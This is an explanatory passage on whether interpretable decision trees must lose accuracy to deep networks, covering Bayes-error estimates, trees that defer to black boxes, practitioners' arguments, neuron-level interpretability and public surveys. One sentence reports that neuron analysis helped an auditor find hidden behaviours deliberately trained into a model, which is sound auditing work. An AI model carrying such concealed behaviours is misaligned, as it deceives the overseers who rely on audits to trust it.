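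### Is disagreement about clothes a kind of noise?

Deep networks predict about 97% of Fashion-MNIST's labels, although untrained crowd workers matched only 83.5% of them. The workers' low score therefore doesn't show that the labels are noisy.

The relevant quantity is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any model could achieve. For two classes, it is

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}\big],$$

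where $\eta(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ has the first label. Ishida and colleagues estimate $\eta(x)$ from the answers of several people. If nine people in ten call a picture a top, it contributes 0.1 to the average. This is how they arrived at their figure of about 3.5% for Fashion-MNIST, with the ten classes merged into two groups.

The method fails if people answer a different question from the one behind the original labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows this on CIFAR-10, also with two groups of classes. A vision transformer was wrong on only 0.05% of the test images, which is below the estimated lowest possible error, so the estimate was too high. Having too few answers per image can't be the reason, because Ushio and colleagues prove that this makes the estimate too low on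 average, and by less than 0.3 percentage points with 50 answers per image.

They point instead to how the labels were made. The CIFAR-10 images came from web searches for each class name and were then shrunk to 32×32 pixels. The people whose answers went into the estimate saw only the shrunken versions, so they were less certain. Fashion-MNIST, whose labels come from Zalando's catalogue, has the same difference.

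Ushio and colleagues correct for this with isotonic calibration, which adjusts the crowd's percentages to match how often the original label actually occurs. If 70% of people call each picture in some group a top, but the catalogue labels 98% of the group as tops, the method replaces 70% with 98%. They prove that the corrected estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the data grow, provided that the crowd ranks the images in the right order. Matching the label frequencies alone isn't enough. If both classes are equally common, assigning 50% to every image matches them perfectly but implies a Bayes error of 50%, even when every image is easy.

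No model can have a lower error rate on new images than the Bayes error, which comes from labels that the images don't fully determine. A network's error rate is therefore an upper limit on the Bayes error. The best network cited for Fashion-MNIST is wrong on 3.09% of the test images, with a standard error of 0.17 points, so at most about 3.5% of the catalogue labels can be unpredictable from the thumbnails. The single tree is wrong on 20%, which means more than 16 points of its error come from the tree and not from the data.

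The disagreement therefore counts as noise if the model has to predict what a random shopper would say. But researchers compare trees and networks on predicting the catalogue label, where there is very little noise. Even the crowd's disagreement would hide little of the difference between models. In the two-group version, a flip rate of 3.5% spread evenly over the images would shrink any gap by only 7%.

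### Noise or meaningful features?

Rudin's original article stresses meaningful features to explain why simple models succeed, while her 2025 paper stresses noise. Most of the tabular datasets Rudin discusses have both, and raw photographs have neither, so these cases can't show which one matters. Comparing a few results from different datasets helps. The last row of the comparison table uses features from a trained ResNet-18 instead of pixels, as in Wan and colleagues' experiments.

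| Data | Noisy labels? | Single tree | Less readable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit records | Yes | About 72% (optimised) | 72.7% (support vector machine) | About 1 point |
| MIMIC-IV hospital records | Yes | 67.43% AUC (CART) | 75.06% AUC (XGBoost) | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | Hardly | 30.46% (CART) | 96.0% (ResNet-18) | 65.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, neural features | Hardly | 93.97% (ordinary tree) | 94.97% (ResNet-18) | 1.0 point |

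The two CIFAR-10 rows have the same labels and therefore the same noise, yet changing the features removes almost the whole gap. So a tree doesn't need noisy labels to come close to a network's accuracy. The hospital records suggest that noise isn't enough either, at least for a tree grown by CART. For images, the choice of features matters far more than noise, but the features that close the gap come from a network that nobody can interpret.

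### What the critics say

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defend a modest version of the trade-off, in which improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable for some real-world tasks. This is logically compatible with Rudin's view, since she denies only that the trade-off is general, but they disagree about how common such tasks are.

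Crook and colleagues use the history of image recognition to challenge Rudin's view that if a black box can find a useful pattern, a skilled enough researcher might build a transparent model that finds it too. Researchers spent decades designing image features by hand, but networks that learned their own features became more accurate. People recognise objects effortlessly but can't express what they know as rules about pixels, and there may be too many useful features to write down one by one. The argument is stronger for CIFAR-10 than for Fashion-MNIST, where a support vector machine using hand-designed edge features reached 92.6% accuracy.

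One objection to the Rashomon argument is that Rudin assumes without proof that Rashomon sets are large and contain simple models. Semenova and colleagues partly answer this for noisy tabular data, but not for photographs. Another objection, which Lipton raised, is that a decision tree stops being explainable if it grows very large. This seems the most damaging objection for images.

The remaining objection is that a simple model may exist without anyone being able to find it. Rudin's side has made progress on this with an algorithm that found the seven-leaf credit tree in 8.1 seconds. But that problem had only 23 features, and a Fashion-MNIST image has 784.

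Other authors also expect the trade-off mainly where inputs are raw or relationships are complicated. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, accepts Rudin's point for structured data but says the trade-off becomes apparent when the function is complex and there is enough data to learn it. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests the gap may be larger for high-dimensional data and subtle patterns. The accuracy gaps on CIFAR-10 support both claims.

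Researchers have also challenged the other side of the trade-off, the assumption that simple models are easier to understand. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Andrew Bell and colleagues on public-policy problems. They tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its important features, and asked how well people felt they understood it. They found no direct trade-off with accuracy, but the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that the dispute continues partly because there is no objective measure of interpretability.

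Crook and colleagues propose adding time as a third factor in the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. With more time, a team may improve both, but at any fixed deadline it may still have to choose between them. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more effort and considers that effort worthwhile when the stakes are high. Crook and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give a team with a black box the same extra time, which it could spend working out what its network has learned.

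## Can a tree handle the easy images and pass on the rest?

A tree can label the inputs it handles well and pass the rest to a black box. On tables of measurements, a few small trees that label at least three quarters of the inputs can come close to XGBoost's accuracy. On bird photographs, a tree labelled 57% of the images and matched a less readable model, but it needed a network to describe each bird first. Nobody seems to have published such a test on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. The approach leaves the hardest inputs, where mistakes are most common, without a readable explanation.

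### When should a leaf defer?

In a tree with deferral, some leaves carry a label and others carry the instruction to defer, which means that a black box such as a deep network labels the inputs that arrive there. Coverage is the share of inputs that the tree labels itself. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, train such trees by minimising

$$R + \lambda U ,$$

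where $R$ is the share of training inputs that the tree and the black box together get wrong, $U$ is the share that the tree defers, and $\lambda$ is the price of deferring one input, measured in errors. At $\lambda = 0.2$, five deferrals cost as much as one error.

Suppose that 300 training images reach a leaf labelled "coat", and 120 of them show other garments. The black box misclassifies 24 of the 300. At $\lambda = 0.1$, deferring gives a penalty of $24 + 0.1 \times 300 = 54$, compared with 120 for keeping the label, so the leaf should defer. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty for deferring rises to 144, so the leaf should keep its label. The choice changes at $\lambda = 0.32$, because deferring avoids 96 errors on 300 images, or 0.32 per image.

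Here is the same calculation for an invented tree with four leaves and 1,000 images.

| Leaf | Images | Errors with the leaf's label | Errors of the black box | Errors avoided per deferred image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandal | 300 | 15 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Trouser | 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Coat | 300 | 120 | 24 | 0.32 |
| Shirt | 200 | 90 | 30 | 0.30 |

The tree alone is right on 76.5% of the images, and the black box alone is right on 93.8%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the coat and shirt leaves defer, giving 92.1% accuracy at 50% coverage. At $\lambda = 0.31$, only the coat leaf defers, giving 86.1% accuracy at 70% coverage.

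A user could also require the tree to label at least, say, 75% of the images. The coat leaf is then too large to defer, but deferring the shirt leaf alone raises accuracy to 82.5%. No value of $\lambda$ produces this solution, because any value low enough to defer the shirt leaf also defers the coat leaf. Schwartz and colleagues constructed data on which choosing a $\lambda$ loses almost 25 points in this way. On 13 real datasets, however, it lost less than 0.3 points on average.

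The idea is older than its use with trees. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) studied lists of if-then rules that pass some inputs to a black box, and argued that hybrids turn the trade-off between accuracy and transparency into "something we measure and optimize". It also suggests that a hybrid can beat its black box, since a simple model is less likely to overfit on the inputs it handles. The paper's theoretical support for this is a loose bound, but *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022) provides an example, using a soft tree and a deep network together to predict shop sales. The hybrid sent 43% of the cases to the tree. On those cases, a tree's typical error was 92 and a network's was 121. On the remaining cases, the tree's error was more than twice the network's.

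### Does the black box have to shape the tree?

Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways to train a tree with deferral:

- *CART-and-convert* grows an ordinary tree with CART and only then decides which leaves should defer, as in the example above.
- *PI-CART* takes the black box into account at every split. Its impurity measure equals ordinary entropy unless the black box is informative enough at that node to justify the price $\lambda$. It therefore favours splits that separate inputs the black box handles well from inputs it handles badly.
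- *PI-Branches* searches for the tree with the lowest total of errors, deferral costs and a penalty per leaf, instead of choosing splits greedily.

Each method's score is the best accuracy it reached at each level of coverage, averaged over all levels. Over 15 datasets, CART-and-convert averaged 84.8, and both PI-CART and PI-Branches averaged 85.4. The differences reached 11 points on a few small datasets, but no method was consistently best. Someone who already has a CART tree and a black-box model can therefore get most of the benefit by relabelling the tree's leaves.

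All 15 datasets are tables, on subjects such as spam and heart disease. The average leaves out three artificial problems in which no single feature helps much in predicting the label, as with parity. Greedy splitting is known to fail on such problems, and on one of them PI-Branches scored 72.5 while CART-and-convert got at most 54.3. The average also leaves out two larger datasets on which PI-Branches ran out of memory. One of these has 112 features and about 8,000 examples, so an exact search over the 784 pixels and 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST is probably out of reach. PI-Branches also needs yes/no features, so the researchers reduced each numerical feature to whether it lies above or below its median, which would discard most of the information in a pixel.

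A theorem partly explains why simple conversion does so well. For problems with two classes, Schwartz and colleagues prove that at any coverage, the converted tree's error rate exceeds the best possible one by at most

$$\hat{R}\,(1 - 2R^*) + \delta + \alpha .$$

Here $\hat{R}$ and $R^*$ are the error rates of the CART tree and the best tree, both without deferral. The term $\delta$ measures how far the conversion falls short of the best choice of leaves, and $\alpha$ measures how unevenly the black box's errors are spread over the inputs. If CART finds the best tree and the other two terms are zero, the bound becomes $R^*(1-2R^*)$. This is largest at $R^* = 1/4$, where it equals $1/8$, or 12.5 percentage points. For a tree with a 5% error rate, it is 4.5 points.

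The proof uses the fact that with two classes, the majority label in a leaf is right at least half the time. Deferring therefore avoids at most one error for every two inputs deferred, which limits how much a cleverly grown tree can gain. With ten classes, the majority label can be wrong for up to 90% of the inputs in a leaf, so the bound doesn't carry over to Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. Even with two classes, 12.5 points is a lot, more than the gap between a single tree and XGBoost on Fashion-MNIST and about twenty times the average difference in the experiments.

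The bound is also useless when the black box is much better on some inputs than on others. To show this, Schwartz and colleagues built a dataset on which the black box is always right on half of the inputs and guesses on the other half. One feature marks the two halves but is unrelated to the label, so CART gains nothing by splitting on it. PI-CART and PI-Branches do split on it, and both clearly beat CART-and-convert. Schwartz and colleagues found no such advantage on real tabular data, but a network's accuracy on photographs may well vary more between inputs, since some classes are much harder to recognise than others.

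### Birds described by 112 concepts

Schwartz and colleagues also tested deferral on photographs, using a concept bottleneck model, a design Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020. A network first predicts named concepts from the pixels, such as whether a bird's bill is black, and a second model then predicts the label from the concepts alone. Concepts can be soft, such as a score of 0.8 for a black bill, or hard, meaning yes or no. A person who sees that a concept is wrong can correct it and get a new label. The second model is supposed to be readable, but researchers often use a small neural network for it.

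The dataset, CUB-200, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and a list of 112 concepts. The usual second stage is a network with about 60,000 weights. Schwartz and colleagues replaced it with a tree of depth 8, which can have up to 256 leaves, enough for one per species. If the tree defers, an Inception v3 network with 22.2 million weights classifies the bird directly from the pixels. With hard concepts, the tree matched the accuracy of the soft concept bottleneck model at 57% coverage.

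In one example, two kingfishers both have a black bill and black upperparts, and neither has a black breast or an "all-purpose" bill. The next test is for a grey back. One bird doesn't have one, and the tree goes on to label it correctly as a green kingfisher. The other does, and after two more tests, on the forehead and the shape of the bill, the tree defers to the black box, which correctly labels the bird as a belted kingfisher. A reader can see which features led to the deferral, but not how the network recognised the species.

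A tree can match a concept bottleneck model and still be far less accurate than an unrestricted network. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, measured the accuracy of both kinds of network on CUB-200. A ResNet-101 classified 88% of the birds correctly, while a concept bottleneck model built on it classified 65% correctly. With a vision transformer, the scores were 92% and 86%. Schwartz and colleagues used a different network, so these gaps may not apply to their model.

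The concepts also come from a network, a second Inception v3, so every photograph passes through a large network whether or not the tree defers. That network might predict a grey back for a green bird, and the tree could still choose the right species. The tree's path explains only how the label follows from the predicted concepts, so the objection to opaque backbones applies here too.

Ghosh and colleagues had already reached higher coverage on the same bird images without trees. They started from a trained black box and extracted a series of "experts", each labeling some of the images using logical formulas over the concepts. A final network labels the images that no expert covers. Six experts based on the ResNet-101 covered 90% of the images and labeled 86% of those correctly. Including the images left to the final network, accuracy was 84%, four points below the original black box. However,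 neural networks choose which expert handles an image, so a reader can't follow that choice the way they can in Schwartz and colleagues' tree.

These figures imply that the final network got only about two thirds of its images right:

$$\frac{0.84 - 0.9 \times 0.86}{0.1} = 0.66 .$$

The published scores are rounded, so the true figure could be up to ten points higher or lower. The original black box also did badly on the images left over at the end. Deferral works best when the black box is accurate on the images that are hard for the readable model, but some photographs are hard for both.

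### Several small trees in a row

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) tries to shrink the share of inputs that reach the black box. The paper, which Cynthia Rudin co-wrote, accepts that a single tree falls short on some datasets, mostly those with little noise. It instead uses a sequence of small trees. Each tree labels most of the inputs it receives and defers the rest to the next tree, and only the last one defers to a black box.

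Training repeats these steps, for up to six trees in the experiments:

1. Train a black box, here XGBoost, on the weighted training data. All weights start at 1.
2. Fit a small tree that can label inputs or defer, with a penalty for each split and each deferral.
3. If the new tree reduces the number of inputs still deferred, add it to the sequence. Otherwise stop.
4. Reweight the data to emphasise the inputs still deferred and those close to them.

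Adding a second tree for the deferred inputs can take fewer splits than enlarging the first, because the second tree serves all the deferring leaves of the first. Within a single tree, each of those leaves would need its own copy. Suppose each split is penalized as much as 5 errors and each deferral as much as 0.1 errors. If one leaf of the best possible tree defers 500 inputs, the total penalty for those deferrals is 50. A subtree that matched the black box on these inputs must then have at least 11 leaves, because one with fewer would have a smaller penalty than the deferrals and the best tree would already contain it.

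The weights deal with overfitting. A black box can look especially accurate on inputs where it has memorised the training data, and these are inputs that a simple tree will be tempted to defer. Training the next stage only on deferred inputs would also leave it with little data. Heile and colleagues therefore give each deferred input a weight of 1 and every other input a weight of

$$(1-\mu)(1+d)^{-\gamma},$$

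where $d$ is how far the input's features would have to change for the trees to defer it. They measure the change in ranks, so moving one feature from its median to its maximum counts as 0.5. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, an input right beside the deferred region has a weight of almost 0.8, and one at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.2.

The table shows test accuracy for five of the 25 datasets when the trees could defer at most 25% of the inputs. The last column gives the share they actually deferred.

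| Dataset | Single tree | Sequence of trees with XGBoost | XGBoost alone | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 15% |
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 19% |
| Telescope signals | 85.4% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 23% |
| RL (competition data) | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 14% |

On the first three datasets, the sequence closed at least 90% of the gap between a single tree and XGBoost, but on RL it closed only about half. When it deferred around 40% of inputs, it came within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets, which none of the earlier hybrid methods in the comparison could do without deferring most inputs. At 50% deferral, short paths averaging 7.5 tests or fewer were enough to come within two points on every dataset.

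These gaps are small compared with those on images, and none of the 25 datasets consists of pixels. The telescope data come from images, but the models receive measurements taken from those images. XGBoost is also a weak black box for photographs, as its CIFAR-10 score showed, but the method would work with a deep network in its place.

### How much could a tree cover on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10?

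As of December 2026, there seems to be no published deferral result for a tree on either benchmark. The scores of ordinary trees and deep networks do, however, set an upper limit on coverage. If a tree labels a share $c$ of the images, the hybrid's accuracy can't exceed the tree's overall accuracy plus $1-c$, even if the network gets every deferred image right. To stay within two points of the network alone, we therefore need

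$$c \le a_{\text{tree}} + 1 - (a_{\text{network}} - 0.02),$$

where $a_{\text{tree}}$ and $a_{\text{network}}$ are the two accuracies. With the scores of the tuned CART trees and the reference networks used earlier, this gives at most 85% coverage on Fashion-MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10.

Real coverage would be lower than this limit, probably much lower on CIFAR-10. To reach the limit, the tree would have to keep every image it gets right and defer nearly all the others, but a leaf must defer all its images or none. On Fashion-MNIST, a tree could plausibly keep most trousers, bags and shoes and defer the shirts, coats and pullovers. On CIFAR-10, a tree that is right 30% of the time is unlikely to have many leaves in which almost all the images belong to one class. A tree that uses neural features has little need to defer on CIFAR-10, since it is already almost as accurate as its network.

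### The deferred inputs are where the mistakes are

Heile and colleagues compared error rates for a single tree with deferral, before adding further stages.

| Dataset | Errors on inputs the tree labels | Errors on deferred inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Phishing websites | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Wine quality | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 31.6% | 36.2% |

If the tree deferred 20% of the inputs, those inputs would account for about 70% of all errors on bike rentals and 80% on phishing websites. They would account for a much smaller share on the COMPAS data, where chance plays a large part in the outcome and no model does well.

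This is a serious drawback if the purpose of reading a model is to catch its mistakes. The reader gets a clear path for the websites the tree handles, which it labels correctly more than 99% of the time, but no explanation for the one in five passed to the black box, which gets one in eight of them wrong. Heile and colleagues can simplify the final XGBoost model because it only has to handle the deferred inputs, but on bike rentals it still runs an average of about 3,200 tests per deferred input, down from 5,500. In the bird experiment, deferred photographs also bypass the concepts, so a person can't correct those concepts. Ghosh and colleagues found that replacing 20 predicted concepts with their true values on the harder images raised their experts' accuracy from 91% to 96%.

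Coverage can therefore make a model seem more transparent than it is. A hybrid with 80% coverage explains 80% of its predictions, but perhaps only 20% of its mistakes. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), an early paper on the approach, states that a hybrid "is not a pure interpretable model".

The drawback matters less if people want to know what would change a particular decision, since they may want that for easy cases as much as for hard ones. Deferral is also informative, because a path that ends in a deferring leaf describes a kind of input on which the tree is unreliable. A user can check those inputs more carefully or send them to a person instead of a network. Research on "learning to defer" already trains models to hand uncertain cases to human experts, but as Schwartz and colleagues point out, it aims to reduce mistakes and doesn't require the model or its decision to defer to be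 readable.

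## On what grounds do practitioners accept or refuse the loss of accuracy?

Practitioners may accept lower accuracy so that they can trace and contest errors, detect learned shortcuts before deployment, or tell people the true reason for a decision. Those who refuse argue that the extra errors harm people directly, that thorough testing can show a model is reliable without explaining it, and that engineers can study a deep network after training it. If a tree is right 80% of the time and a network 96%, a reviewer has to correct four fifths of the tree's errors to match the network's accuracy. When members of the public had to choose, most preferred accuracy in medicine but gave more weight to explanations in hiring and criminal justice.

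Practitioners have to choose between readability and accuracy only if the readable model is less accurate. INSEAD Knowledge describes a comparison on nearly 100 benchmark datasets, from areas such as pricing and bankruptcy, in which a readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70%. Those who work with raw photographs can rarely avoid the choice.

### Reasons to accept the loss

Suppose a bank uses a decision tree to assess loans and rejects an applicant because their recorded income is below 30,000 euros. If the applicant earns 34,000, the path through the tree shows which entry to correct. If the entry is right but the rule is unreasonable, the applicant can challenge the rule. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, points out that people can correct wrong data without understanding the model, but can't dispute its reasoning unless they know what it was.

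The bank also benefits, because if it moves the threshold to 25,000, only applicants who reach that test with an income between the old and new thresholds will take a different branch. Engineers who find a similar mistake in a deep network usually have to retrain it on more or different data, and they can't be sure what else will change.

Readable models can also reveal shortcuts. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Hospitals usually send people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowers their death rate. A hospital that used these scores to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for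 asthma and change it.

The network's prediction was arguably correct, since patients with asthma did die less often under standard care. The mistake would have been to use it to judge how ill patients would be without that care. Practitioners could avoid this by asking beforehand which questions the data can answer. But they would first have to think of asthma, and seeing a weight with the wrong sign is a good reminder to do so.

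Medical images contain shortcuts as well. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. Knowing the source helps a network predict pneumonia if the disease is more common among one hospital's patients, but it doesn't help at a new hospital. The researchers found the weakness by testing networks on X-rays from other hospitals, so shortcuts can also be found without reading the model.

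Some reasons for accepting the loss don't depend on the number of errors. Buijsman describes several arguments that people have a right to explanations even if the outcomes stay the same. According to these arguments, people need to know how an institution decides so that they can plan their lives and argue their own case, and explanations limit the power of whoever runs the system. An explanation can serve these purposes only if it gives the real reason for the decision. In a law review article, Babic and Cohen (2023) conclude that it is better to face a loss of accuracy openly than to rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold".

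These reasons apply more to loan decisions than to image classification. A bank customer can dispute a test on income, but nobody can judge the fairness of testing whether pixel 412 has a brightness below 87.

### Reasons to refuse it

The most direct reason to refuse a loss of accuracy is that wrong answers do harm. A less accurate screening system misses more disease and sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests, and being able to trace how the model missed a tumour doesn't help the patient who has it.

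Medicine also has a long history of using treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Relying on plausible explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, patients are safer with a treatment that has passed a good trial than with one that has only a convincing explanation.

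Applied to AI, validation would involve several steps:

1. Define the task for which people may use the system, as regulators do for a drug.
2. Test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, and find the conditions under which it fails.
3. Compare it with current practice in a prospective trial that measures effects on patients.
4. Keep checking its accuracy after deployment, because patients and equipment change.

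An early example is a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 after a trial with 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected about 87% of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared about 91% of the other patients. The system looks for particular kinds of damage, so it isn't completely opaque, but the trial didn't test whether its reasons were right.

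This evidence is much stronger than an ordinary test score, which can't reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts such as the blue backgrounds in CIFAR-10. Trials in new places can expose a shortcut, but only if it no longer works there.

Buijsman objects that an accurate system doesn't necessarily lead to accurate decisions, because people often make the final choice. In one experiment, people had to identify deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an 85%-accurate system than with a 75%-accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

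Hatherley similarly defends interpretability in medicine against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice", arguing that a less accurate system that doctors understand may help patients more than a more accurate one that they misread or ignore.

These experiments show that trials need to test people and models together, but they don't show that a readable model would fix the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanations, such as scores for how much each feature mattered, have done little to improve people's decisions. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check worked better in a few studies. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better final decisions, this argument gives no reason to reject it.

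He proposes using AI in supporting roles, where people can explain the decision without explaining the model, and avoiding systems whose output is nearly the final decision. Doctors could then still use an opaque network, but they wouldn't simply approve its diagnosis.

### Can engineers study a deep network after training?

If post-hoc methods could reveal how a network works, practitioners could have its accuracy and much of the benefit of transparency. Saliency maps don't do this reliably. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what a trained network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. The maps from some saliency methods changed, as they should, but other methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps can't have shown what the network had learned.

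In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on chest X-rays and found that all seven were significantly worse than a radiologist at marking the diseased area. Some of the poor maps may have correctly shown that the network was relying on the wrong part of the image, but a doctor can't tell that from the map.

A more promising approach is to study neurons, the individual units in a network's layers. Many researchers had given up on reading neurons directly because some seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a famous neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and so has an interest in this conclusion.

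The evidence on images comes from InceptionV1, an older classifier whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata added later improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data, and now counts 99–100% of that layer's neurons as easily interpretable. The improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, so in this case engineers didn't have to give up good training to get interpretable neurons.

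Cammarata also looked at Qwen3-32B, a language model, and considered each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 90% of these directions had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Other researchers have found similar results in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features extracted by a separately trained tool. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled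 cases. But facts were spread over many neurons, and researchers usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons are accurate. Using only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. They also found that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

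A person might not be able to follow a prediction even if every neuron had a clear meaning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model needs to process one token (a word or part of a word) with almost no loss in prediction quality. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The largest model needs a smaller share of its neurons, but a person would still have to follow 286,000 values, compared with ten tests in a decision tree of depth 10.

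Readable neurons therefore seem more useful to developers than to people who want the reason for one decision. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that others had trained into a model. An engineer might use neurons in the same way to look for a shortcut in an image network, without understanding the rest of the network.

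### What people choose

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues measured accuracy and explainability on two public-policy problems: predicting which Portuguese students would fail, and predicting which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed there were enough resources to tutor a quarter of the students or inspect a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision among the quarter of cases that a model ranked highest, which is the share of those cases that it was right to select.

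| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |

If a school district had 250 tutoring places, the tree would give about 145 of them to students who would otherwise fail, and XGBoost about 193. But logistic regression, which Bell and colleagues also count as interpretable, did as well as XGBoost on this task, so the district could avoid the tree's loss of accuracy and still use an interpretable model. On the housing task, XGBoost beat every interpretable model by at least seven points on precision.

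Bell and colleagues then surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one interpretable model (a tree or a linear regression) and one black box, with or without SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. They had to predict the model's output for one case and name its most important feature overall. On average, participants didn't perform significantly differently with interpretable models than with black boxes, and they rated the interpretable ones as more confusing.

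People who saw the tree did worst at naming the most important feature. Many chose the feature at the root or at the bottom of the diagram, although the instructions listed the importance of each feature. Bell and colleagues admit that this task was a poor test, because some people thought the question was about the case in front of them. Everyone, including those who saw the black box, also got a summary of feature importance, so the study didn't compare a readable model with an unexplained one. It does suggest that a tree diagram alone won't make a model clear to the staff who use it.

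van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked members of the public to choose directly. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each met for five days in Manchester and Coventry. They heard experts, discussed four uses of AI, and voted for one of three systems in each case. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than human experts. The second, a random forest, matched the experts and gave a partial explanation. The third, a deep network, was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

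| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Deciding how to deal with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors reasoned that a correct diagnosis saves lives and that a patient who gets a kidney mainly needs to know that it matches. But they thought rejected job applicants could use an explanation to improve their next application. They also doubted that a job had one best candidate, so accuracy mattered less to them in hiring. In decisions about offenders, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision.

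The juries' preference for accuracy in medicine may be less general than the votes suggest. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on hiring and justice were people who would use the systems. The jurors were also told to assume that the network was better than human experts, but a 2019 review of 25 studies, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, found that deep learning was only about as good as health professionals at diagnosis from medical images. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reads the juries' findings as a sign of ambivalence. Even in the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important that the person get an explanation.

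Doctors may see this differently because they have to answer for decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. But the survey didn't ask them to give up any accuracy for explainability, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, tested how much people's views on interpretability depend on being asked to choose between it and accuracy. Their seven studies included 2,475 people in the US and UK. When interpretability required no loss of accuracy, people rated its importance at about 3.7 out of 5 on average, and higher for decisions with serious consequences. The ratings stayed at 3.7 or above whether the AI was 60% or 90% accurate.

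In two of the studies, people set a slider between accuracy and explainability, and on average they favoured accuracy. They favoured it more when the stakes were high, which is also when they had rated interpretability as most important. But in the larger study, with 1,344 people, the effect of stakes was tiny. The overall preference wasn't strong either. The published statistics imply that the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people probably preferred explainability.

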